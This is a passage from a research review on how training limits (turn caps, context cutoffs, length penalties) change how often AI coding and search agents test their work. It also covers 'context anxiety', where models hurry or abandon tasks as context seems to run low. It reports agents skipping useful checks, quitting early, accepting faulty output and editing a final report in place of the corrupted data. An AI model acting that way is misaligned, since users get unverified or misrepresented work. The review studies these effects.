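| Equal credit for every turn | No consistent pattern | No consistent pattern | No consistent change |
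| Pressure from the cap | Fall most | Fall most, because attempts are longest | Higher, with more tests |

An average per attempt can't distinguish between these. It can also hide a loss on hard tasks, where discounting hurt most on AppWorld. Even a breakdown by turn might not be conclusive, since an agent that learns a general habit of testing less will also test less when it has plenty of turns left.

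There is good evidence that agents run many checks that change nothing. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent audit its own patches repeatedly. Between 78% and 85% of the audits led to no change in the code. With the audits, the agent solved 36.8% of 500 issues, compared with 37.8% in single attempts, and used 4.6 times as many steps.

Strong agents can do well while writing few tests. According to *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026), GPT-5.2 wrote test files for only 2.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 71.8% of all the tasks, 2.6 percentage points less than Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 could still have run the projects' existing tests, which the 2.4% figure doesn't include.

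However, an outcome reward alone gives an agent no reason to drop a useless test. Training also has to penalize the extra steps, for example through a cap, a discount or division by length. Agents could therefore be dropping tests both because the tests are redundant and because a limit discourages extra steps, with the least useful tests dropped first.

An agent whose first fix is usually right has fewer failures to repair and retest. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) gives an example from Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks whether code meets its specification. During training, submissions to the verifier fell from 2.28 to 1.98 per attempt, and the share of first submissions that passed rose from 52.8% to 66.9%.

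The better first submissions account for the whole decline in checking. After a failed first submission, the agent checked slightly more as training went on, making about 2.7 further submissions per attempt early in training and 3.0 later. These figures assume that every attempt submits at least once and ends when the verifier accepts the code.

Better fixes are a less convincing explanation for the decline in testing in Tang and colleagues' runs. If an agent tests after every fix and stops as soon as the tests pass, its average number of test runs is one divided by the chance that a fix passes. For the average to fall from 2.87 to 1.58, that chance would have to rise from 35% to 63%, but plain GRPO raised the model's solve rate on SWE-bench Verified only from 42.2% to 47.8%. Better fixes could still explain part of the decline, because the agent's own tests are easier to pass than the grader's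 and the agent may have improved more on training tasks it had already seen.

**Equal credit.** Agents probably test more when something is going wrong, so many tests occur in failed attempts. Because GRPO gives every turn in an attempt the same advantage, the update makes these tests less likely, along with everything else the agent did, including submitting without a test. Averaged over enough attempts, these effects cancel, leaving only the difference between testing and not testing at the same point. Equal credit therefore makes learning noisier without favouring fewer tests. If noise were equally likely to push testing up or down, testing would fall in all three runs one time in eight.

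Pressure from the cap is consistent with the short margin of spare turns, but not with the apparent masking or the similar decline in the run with repair advice. Another run could help test this explanation. Its advice named the exact code to change, and attempts averaged only 34 turns, leaving 26 to spare. If testing also fell by about half in that run, the cap would be an unlikely cause, but the published test counts don't include it.

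### More checking under looser limits

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CodeMidas*, trained Xiaomi's model MiMo-V2.5 to rebuild functions that they had removed from existing software. The reward was 0 or 1, as in Tang and colleagues' study, but the agent had up to 500 turns and about 516,000 tokens. The number of different checks it ran after its last edit rose from 2.03 to 2.53 per attempt. It also rose on three benchmarks outside the training data:

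| Benchmark | Checks after the last edit | Turns per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | 0.80 → 0.96 | 37.3 → 50.1 |
| ProgramBench (building whole programs) | 0.93 → 0.99 | 155.1 → 122.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 2.01 → 2.61 | 59.2 → 69.5 |

On ProgramBench, attempts became 21% shorter without any loss of final checks, so an agent can take fewer turns without checking less. Turn counts rose in SWE-Master, but that doesn't show that its agent checked more.

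Unlike the measure in Tang and colleagues' study, this one counts repeated runs of the same check only once and leaves out any check that led to another edit. An agent that stopped rerunning the same tests but tried a wider range of tests at the end could show a decline on one measure and a rise on the other.

Ye and colleagues also compared attempts at the same task by the same version of the model. Attempts in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.6). The checks may not have caused the whole difference, since an attempt that is going well leaves more room for them. Even if they did, 4.2 points is well below the 12 assumed in the running example, and below the 7.1 that would make a six-turn test run worthwhile on the example's ordinary tasks.

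A Huawei-led team found more checking too. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model with a context limit of 200,000 tokens. They compared 420 attempts from the start of a training run with 420 from the end:

| Behaviour | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the test suite | 85.0% | 93.6% |
| Reread a file it had edited | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Reproduced the failure before editing | 6.7% | 11.2% |

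Attempts also grew from 46.6 turns to 83.1, and a longer attempt has more chances to include at least one check. If test runs occurred at random and at a constant rate per turn, the extra length alone would have raised the share of attempts with at least one test run from 85.0% to about 97%. The actual share was slightly lower, so the agent may not have become more likely to run tests on any given turn. Rereading increased by more than length would explain, since the same calculation predicts that about 91% of attempts would include it.

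The scoring rule in this project also favoured long attempts, because Du and colleagues gave full credit for a correct fix even when the attempt reached a limit on turns or tokens. As this rule would suggest, the share of validation attempts that used up their budget by repeating themselves rose from 1.6% to 5.4%. Still, 91.9% of late training attempts ended with an explicit finish, compared with 88.3% of early ones.

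Together, these coding studies fit the idea that tight limits reduce checking and loose limits leave room for it. But the teams used different models, tasks and measures, and Du and colleagues trained each main configuration only once. The 9-billion-parameter model might have tested less even with 500 turns.

### Fewer steps with broader tests

Shorter attempts can also include better tests. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 expert-written tasks. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of new software features (unrelated to Together AI's agent of the same name), the median attempt fell from 150 steps to 98, while the share of tasks solved rose from 26.5% in their own run of the original model to 43.4%. On Terminal-Bench 3, the median fell from 102 steps to 78.

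Both versions of the model reportedly tested often but chose different tests. In one task, default values had to work for both named and unnamed functions. The original model handled only unnamed functions and tested only those. The trained model started with the named example in the specification and then tried several variants.

Mehta and colleagues based these descriptions on pairs of attempts, mostly from tasks that the original model failed and the trained one solved. Such pairs tend to show the trained model at its best, and they leave out any tasks on which it became careless and failed. The step counts cover all the tasks, but the team didn't count tests, so the trained model could have run more or fewer.

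The reward also favoured checking more than an all-or-nothing reward would. A training attempt earned the share of the requested checks that it passed, but a repository task earned nothing if the change broke existing behaviour. Suppose an agent's change passes 10 of 12 requested checks and has a 20% chance of having broken existing behaviour. If running the existing tests lets the agent cut that risk to 5%, its expected reward rises from 0.667 to 0.792. Under an all-or-nothing reward, it would earn 0 either way because the change fails two of the requested checks.

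Training also left out attempts that hit a length limit, and the agent could use a context window of about 262,000 tokens. The result shows that, under a different reward and looser limits, an agent can take fewer steps and apparently test more carefully. It therefore doesn't contradict the decline under Tang and colleagues' 60-turn cap.

Mohsin and colleagues trained an agent directly on the quality of its tests, rewarding a test for failing on fixes known to be wrong and penalizing it for accepting a wrong fix or rejecting a right one. The share of correct fixes among those the agent's tests accepted rose from 26.8% to 41.7%, and the agent also solved more issues. When tests accept that many wrong fixes, the number of test runs is a poor measure of how many errors the agent will catch.

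### Search and computer use

Search agents show a similar mix of efficiency and haste. *KARL* (2026) describes agents that often kept searching after they had found all the evidence they needed. They did this less as training went on, which the paper interprets as a reduction in redundant verification. But on some questions that required complex reasoning, the trained agents stopped too early. A repeated search is not always a check, since it can gather new evidence as well as confirm old findings.

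*Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the number of distinct queries fell during training with two earlier methods. Rewarding the agent for judging its own progress apparently reversed this trend, and its average rose to more than six.

*KnowGPO* (2026) offers a way to distinguish efficient stopping from stopping early on every question. It groups 500 test questions by which training method solved them. On the questions that only the new method solved, its agent averaged 9.83 search turns, compared with 11.55 for the GRPO agent. The shorter searches did no harm there, because this group includes only questions that the new method got right. The questions that only GRPO solved are a better place to look for harm.

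For computer use, the closest measurement is of a separate judge, not the agent doing the work. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge whether another agent had completed its task. The judge can probe the software for missing evidence. Its probing rate fell from 5.70% to 4.28%, while its agreement with the true outcome rose from 77.8% to 81.4%. A judge can sometimes establish failure without checking everything. If a task requires notes on every slide, one slide without notes is enough.

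The reward explicitly favoured this behaviour. Skipping a probe increased both the reward for a correct verdict and the penalty for a wrong one. This gave the judge a reason to skip needless probes and also a reason to keep useful ones, which a turn cap does not provide.

### Letting the tool run the tests

Tang and colleagues responded to the decline by changing the software around the model. Their method, HarnessAdapt-RL, uses a second model to read training attempts and propose changes to the agent's tools and messages. The second model rewrote the agent's patch-preparation tool so that it runs related tests automatically.

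The tool scores the project's test files by how closely their names and locations match the changed files, and by whether they mention the changed functions or classes. It then runs up to two of the best matches for at most 25 seconds in total. The agent receives a short summary of any failures and a reminder to look at them before submitting. Because the tests run inside a call that the agent makes anyway, they use no extra turn and little of the context window.

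The team tested the change by running 184 attempts with the new software and 184 with the old. The pass rate rose by 6.3% in relative terms. If half of the attempts with the old software had passed, this would be about six more passes, which could easily be chance. The new software also included other changes besides the reminder.

The final agent gives somewhat firmer evidence. It solved 2.6 percentage points more tasks across three benchmarks than an agent that kept the first epoch's tools (95% confidence interval: 0.9 to 4.3 points). But it also had a tool for undoing edits and a revised budget reminder that discouraged repeated runs of the full test suite, both added later, so the separate effect of the automatic tests is still unknown.

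The team also tested asking the agent to run another test itself whenever the automatic search found nothing useful. The pass rate fell by 2.3% in relative terms, and the team rejected the change. This small comparison is also noisy, but the result makes sense under a tight cap on turns, because a test the agent runs itself uses a turn and an automatic one does not.

Automatic testing doesn't necessarily make the model more careful. Without any of the added tools and messages, the final agent's solve rate on SWE-bench Verified fell from 57.6% to 52.8%. A model trained without them scored 52.2%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to depend on keeping these tools and messages, including the ones unrelated to testing.

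### An experiment that could settle the cause

A controlled experiment would train the same model on the same tasks in four settings. The turn cap would be either 60 or 150, and a cut-off attempt would earn either 0 or the full grade for its unfinished work. Everything else would stay fixed, including the tools, task order and number of attempts. The context window would have to be large enough that it rarely ended an attempt, and there would be no discount or length penalty.

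Each setting would need at least three training runs, because the largest uncertainty in the existing counts is how much runs differ. Twelve runs, each with as many attempts as Tang and colleagues' plain GRPO, would take about 203,000 attempts. Many laboratories could still run the experiment, since Tang and colleagues trained their 9-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs.

The researchers would record every check, the turn on which it happened, whether it passed and whether the agent then edited its work. They would also record the share of attempts cut off. At regular intervals, they should test all the models under the same cap. Otherwise, an agent stopped at turn 60 might run fewer checks simply because it had fewer turns.

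If the risk of being cut off reduces testing, the decline should be largest when the cap is 60 steps and attempts that reach it get a reward of 0, and much smaller with full credit. Few attempts would reach a cap of 150, so the two scoring rules should give similar results there. If testing declines equally in all four settings, the cap is probably not responsible. If repeated runs of one setting differ as much as the settings do, noisy credit assignment is a more likely explanation.

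The researchers also have to find out whether the lost checks would have caught errors. For each wrong submission, they could run the tests that were available to the agent. If any of them fails, the agent could have found the error before submitting. Counting these errors separately for easy and hard tasks would show where a decline in checking does harm.

Researchers could measure the value of a check more directly by copying an attempt just after the agent finishes its first fix. One copy would submit immediately, while the other would run the tests and make any repairs first. Both would get enough turns to finish. The difference in their success rates is the Δ in the break-even condition, which includes the benefit of repairs. With about 500 pairs and success rates like those in the running example, the standard error of this difference would be about three percentage points.

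Repeating this measurement during training would help distinguish between the explanations. If first fixes improve and Δ shrinks as testing declines, the agent is probably dropping tests it no longer needs. If Δ stays near 12 points while testing falls by half, the agent is skipping checks that would still have helped it correct its work.

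## What agents do after training, when the limit has moved or gone

A training limit matters to users mainly if its effects persist after training. Tang and colleagues train their coding agent with 60 turns and evaluate it with 150, and a user may set no cap at all. An agent that has learned to test its work whenever it has turns to spare should test more once the cap rises, but one that has learned to test less in general will submit at about the same turn as before.

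If a higher cap doesn't improve an agent's success rate, the extra turns may be useless or the agent may not be taking them. Success rates can't fully distinguish the two.

### Testing with more turns than in training

The best evidence of a lasting habit comes from mathematics. *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) trained models to solve problems by writing and running code, with a limit of 2, 4 or 8 interactions per problem, then tested them with limits of 1 to 16. All the models did better when allowed more interactions, but those trained with more gained the most. On AIME competition problems with a limit of 16, the model trained with 8 interactions beat the one trained with 2 by more than ten percentage points, so raising the limit after training didn't make up for a tight limit during it. The paper measured accuracy, and a model can run code either to calculate an answer or to check it, so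 the results don't show which of these habits the model trained with 2 lacked.

*MARS-SQL* (2025) found a much smaller difference in models that write database queries. With 10 turns allowed in testing, a model trained with 10 turns reached 69.88% accuracy and one trained with a single turn reached 67.60%, up from 55.76% before training.

Search agents may not use extra turns when they have them. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) compares four training methods, and none gained more than 0.3 points when the limit was higher in testing than in training. With a limit of 32 turns, agents from two of the methods averaged about eight searches and agents from the other two averaged four, so a higher limit could hardly have affected most of their attempts.

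Other agents do benefit from more turns than they had in training. The agent in *TRUST-SQL* (2026) has to discover how a database is organized before it can query it. After training with a limit of 10 turns, it did best with 15, which the paper attributes to recovery from early mistakes in exploring the database. Raising the limit to 12 during training, however, made training unstable.

In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), an information-seeking agent trained with at most 20 turns kept its lead over one trained with a comparison method when the limit rose to 50. At that limit, the 4-billion-parameter version succeeded 26 percentage points more often. Its training included rewards based on the agent's own beliefs, which apparently led it to keep gathering evidence. *IterResearch* (2025) reports that raising a web-research agent's limit from 2 turns to 2,048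 increased its accuracy on 200 difficult search questions from 5.5% to 50.1%, although it used only about 80 turns on average. In both cases, the gains seem to come from longer searches rather than from checks on finished answers.

*Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach, 2025) reports the closest test of checking. The researchers trained a model to improve an existing answer one revision at a time. On mathematics problems, the answers it practised on had already been revised fewer than two times on average. In testing, the researchers asked for 16 revisions in a row, and on most of the problem sets the model was still correcting more answers than it spoiled at the end. The net gain was small: 2.0 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for ordinary GRPO and a loss of 0.4 for the untrained model. The software requested every revision, so the result shows that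 the skill carried over to longer sequences, but not that the model would choose to recheck its work.

Some agents keep going after they have done enough. *SynthDCB* (2026) tests models that operate simulated devices. Stopping every attempt at turn 10 and grading what the actions so far would eventually achieve gave success rates 19.0 to 44.8 percentage points higher than counting only attempts the agent had already ended. The agents may have spent the later turns confirming their work, or they may not have recognized that it was done. Extending cut-off attempts to 50 turns raised success by 0.13 points for each GPT model and by 14.7 for Gemini, so the benefit of extra turns depends heavily on the model.

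### Testing with fewer turns than in training

Song and colleagues tested SWE-Master with turn caps from 25 to 150, keeping the context window fixed at 128,000 tokens. The solve rate rose to 61.4% and flattened beyond 125 turns. But the agent had also trained with a cap of 150, so the experiment shows how it copes with tighter limits and doesn't test it beyond its training limit.

The version before reinforcement learning is better evidence of what an agent does with extra turns. It had learned from worked examples of at most 100 turns and 80,000 tokens, but its solve rate also kept rising until the cap reached about 125 turns, so it could evidently continue past the length of its examples.

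Reinforcement learning then made the agent use more of its allowed turns. Its attempts most often lasted 120 to 140 turns, just under the cap, whereas the earlier version tended to submit sooner. It also ran more shell commands and made more edits, which Song and colleagues interpret as repeated testing and debugging. That interpretation is reasonable, but agents also use shell commands to find files and read code, so the number of extra checks is unknown.

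Habits learned with plenty of turns can become a disadvantage when turns are scarce. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO and tested it with all or part of its training allowance. They also trained a version whose allowance varied between 10% and 100% from one task group to the next. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts:

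| Task and full allowance | Turns allowed in testing | Untrained | Fixed allowance in training | Varied allowance in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid), 70 turns | 25% | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 |
| | 100% | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT (programming), 10 turns | 25% | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 |
| | 100% | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| BFCL v3 (function calls), 24 turns | 25% | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
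| | 100% | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| InterCode-SQL (database queries), 10 turns | 25% | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 |
| | 100% | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

The model trained with a fixed number of turns did no better than the untrained model on any of the tasks when given a quarter of the turns. The prompt stated the total and remaining turns, so that information alone wasn't enough for the model to adapt.

Zhu and colleagues traced much of the benefit of training to recovery from errors. Given the same situation, the trained model chose the better next action in only 46.8% of cases on DeepCoder-MT and 42.8% on FrozenLake. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before, it did so in 67.3% and 65.7% of cases. The experiment didn't measure how often the agent looked for mistakes.

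Varying the allowance helped most under tight limits and didn't hurt performance on these tasks at the full allowance. Attempts that exceeded their allowance still earned 0. Zhu and colleagues didn't count tests, so we don't know whether the agent also learned to save its checks for when its allowance left room for them.

The agents in *AdaTurn* (2026) search images over several turns and learn to give an answer when they reach the turn limit. Every version beat Mini-o3, an earlier agent, when both had only four turns.

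### Persistence learned from short and long examples

Agents can learn when to stop without any turn cap or reward. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate about 59,400 attempts by a stronger model. The study's labels, 4K to 16K, give the number of response tokens, counted from the beginning, that the model learned from in each example. They don't refer to the context window or a limit in testing.

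The model made eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench:

| Tokens used from each example | Successful attempts | Successes after an error | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 78 | 61 | 24 | 2 |
| 8K | 97 | 72 | 25 | 5 |
| 12K | 111 | 82 | 29 | 6 |
| 16K | 110 | 83 | 26 | 4 |

The 4K agent gave up too easily. On a web-scraping task, it saw the bug but never recovered from it. Sometimes it dismissed the faulty output as acceptable, and sometimes it edited the final report instead of the corrupted data behind it. Cutting a training example short removes the later stages, where the stronger model deals with failures and checks its repairs, so the agent had seen less of that behaviour.

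Longer examples helped most on tasks that required a recovery. In one task, the agent has to repair an old Fortran program after a build fails, and successes rose from two in eight with 4K to seven in eight with 16K. The 16K agent was more persistent but not reliably more careful. It broke working solutions while trying to fix trivial faults, and in other attempts at the web-scraping task it checked only superficial features and stopped while real errors remained.

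Training in stages reduced the problem. When the researchers trained on the first 8K tokens and then extended the long examples to 16K, successful attempts rose from 110 to 123. Keeping only the 75% of long examples that were most predictable to the model raised the total to 126. Most of the gain therefore came from the staged schedule, which also included extra training.

### Context anxiety

Some models hurry to finish when they seem to be running out of context. The software company Cognition noticed this while adapting its coding agent, Devin, to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it believed its context window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and its wrong estimates were very precise. Cognition called this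 behaviour "context anxiety", though the term needn't imply that the model feels anything.

Reminders at the start of the prompt weren't enough to stop the behavior, so Cognition added more at the end. The company also enabled a context window of one million tokens but capped use at 200,000, after which the model behaved normally.

Cognition's account gives no figures for how often this happened, but it does say that Sonnet 4.5 was more inclined than its predecessors to write and run short tests. The model ran many commands in parallel early on and became more cautious as its context window filled, so a user could see thorough checking in the first half of a long task and hasty work in the second.

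Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* also describes Sonnet 4.5 ending tasks too early as it approached its context limit. In a post on harnesses for long-running work, Anthropic reports that compaction alone didn't solve this. Its engineers had to restart the agent in an empty context window with a handover file, which made runs slower and more complicated.

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, regardless of the size of its compaction budget. Either stopping early or poor summaries could explain this, and Anthropic presents the result as evidence about which information models keep.

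### Whether later models still do it

The behaviour seems to have weakened in the next generation. *A Harness Is a Hypothesis About What the Model Cannot Do Yet*, a commentary on Anthropic's harness post, reports that the behaviour was less severe in Claude Opus 4.5, which could work in one continuous session with automatic compaction.

The tendency to finish when context runs low has not disappeared. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, an NVIDIA report from November 2026, Devoto, Vem and colleagues gave four recent models a tool for summarizing parts of their own history. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 usually responded to a warning about its context by giving its final answer, while the other three mostly made room and continued. Opus used the tool in only 4% of tasks, compared with 42–53% for the others, and at small budgets it scored lower than it did with automatic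 summaries.

This differs from what Cognition saw because the warning was accurate: the budget was a hard limit. Finishing was therefore reasonable for a model that didn't use the tool.

Devoto and colleagues use the term "context anxiety" for another habit, summarizing the context long before it is necessary. Told to wait until the budget was 85% full, Kimi K3 first summarized at about 84% of a 128,000-token budget. Without that instruction, it did so at 29%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with a 256,000-token budget, first summarized at 83% with the instruction and 40% without it. At budgets of 128,000 tokens and above, both models scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than with automatic summaries. Because one sentence in the prompt changed the timing so much, developers have at least some control over the habit.

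### Possible causes

None of these accounts shows that context cutoffs in training caused context anxiety. They don't give the cutoffs or scoring rules used to train Sonnet 4.5, and none compares versions of a model trained with and without cutoffs. A causal link is still plausible, because an agent that earns nothing when its window overflows has a reason to finish early.

Cognition's remedy does count against one alternative explanation, that the model was losing track of a long history. The remedy changed only the apparent limit, and the history could still grow to 200,000 tokens, so the model was evidently responding to the apparent limit.

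Poor estimates could make that room look too small. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) tested six models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that takes more moves with each added disk. All the problems fitted within the models' output limits. In responses with a complaint that the problem was too long, the models overestimated the tokens used by about 24%. In the other responses, they underestimated them by 19%. Accuracy was about 15 percentage points lower in responses with complaints, after allowing for the model and the number of disks.

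The researchers asked for each estimate after the model had finished, so a bad estimate may have accompanied the decision to give up without causing it. Surprisingly, giving up in this way accounted for 73.4% of failures by Claude Sonnet 3.7 but only 10.7% by Sonnet 4.5, even though that model prompted the term. Results from puzzles answered in one response may not apply near the end of a long coding session.

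Explicit length penalties, as distinct from cutoffs, may also teach agents to save tokens even when they have room. Devoto and colleagues conjecture that this happened with Kimi K3, whose training penalized overly long attempts.

Training on worked examples could have a similar effect. The 4K terminal agent learned to quit early from shortened examples alone, without any reward. If a model's examples all end well before the window is full, it gets little training on working close to the limit.

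Fine-tuning can reduce the behaviour, whatever caused it. Igbinedion and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter model on correct solutions that contained no complaints about length. Its average complaint score on seven-disk puzzles, which were not in the training data, fell from 0.63 to 0.34. A version trained on all correct solutions, including those with complaints, solved 46.7% of five-disk puzzles, compared with 83.3% for the version trained without complaints and 76.7% for the original model.

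Researchers could test whether context cutoffs cause agents to skip checks by training copies of one model with different cutoffs, then giving them identical histories and changing only the stated size of the window. If cutoffs teach agents to hurry, the copies trained with tight cutoffs should skip more checks as the stated limit approaches than those trained with looser ones, even when all the copies estimate the remaining room equally well.
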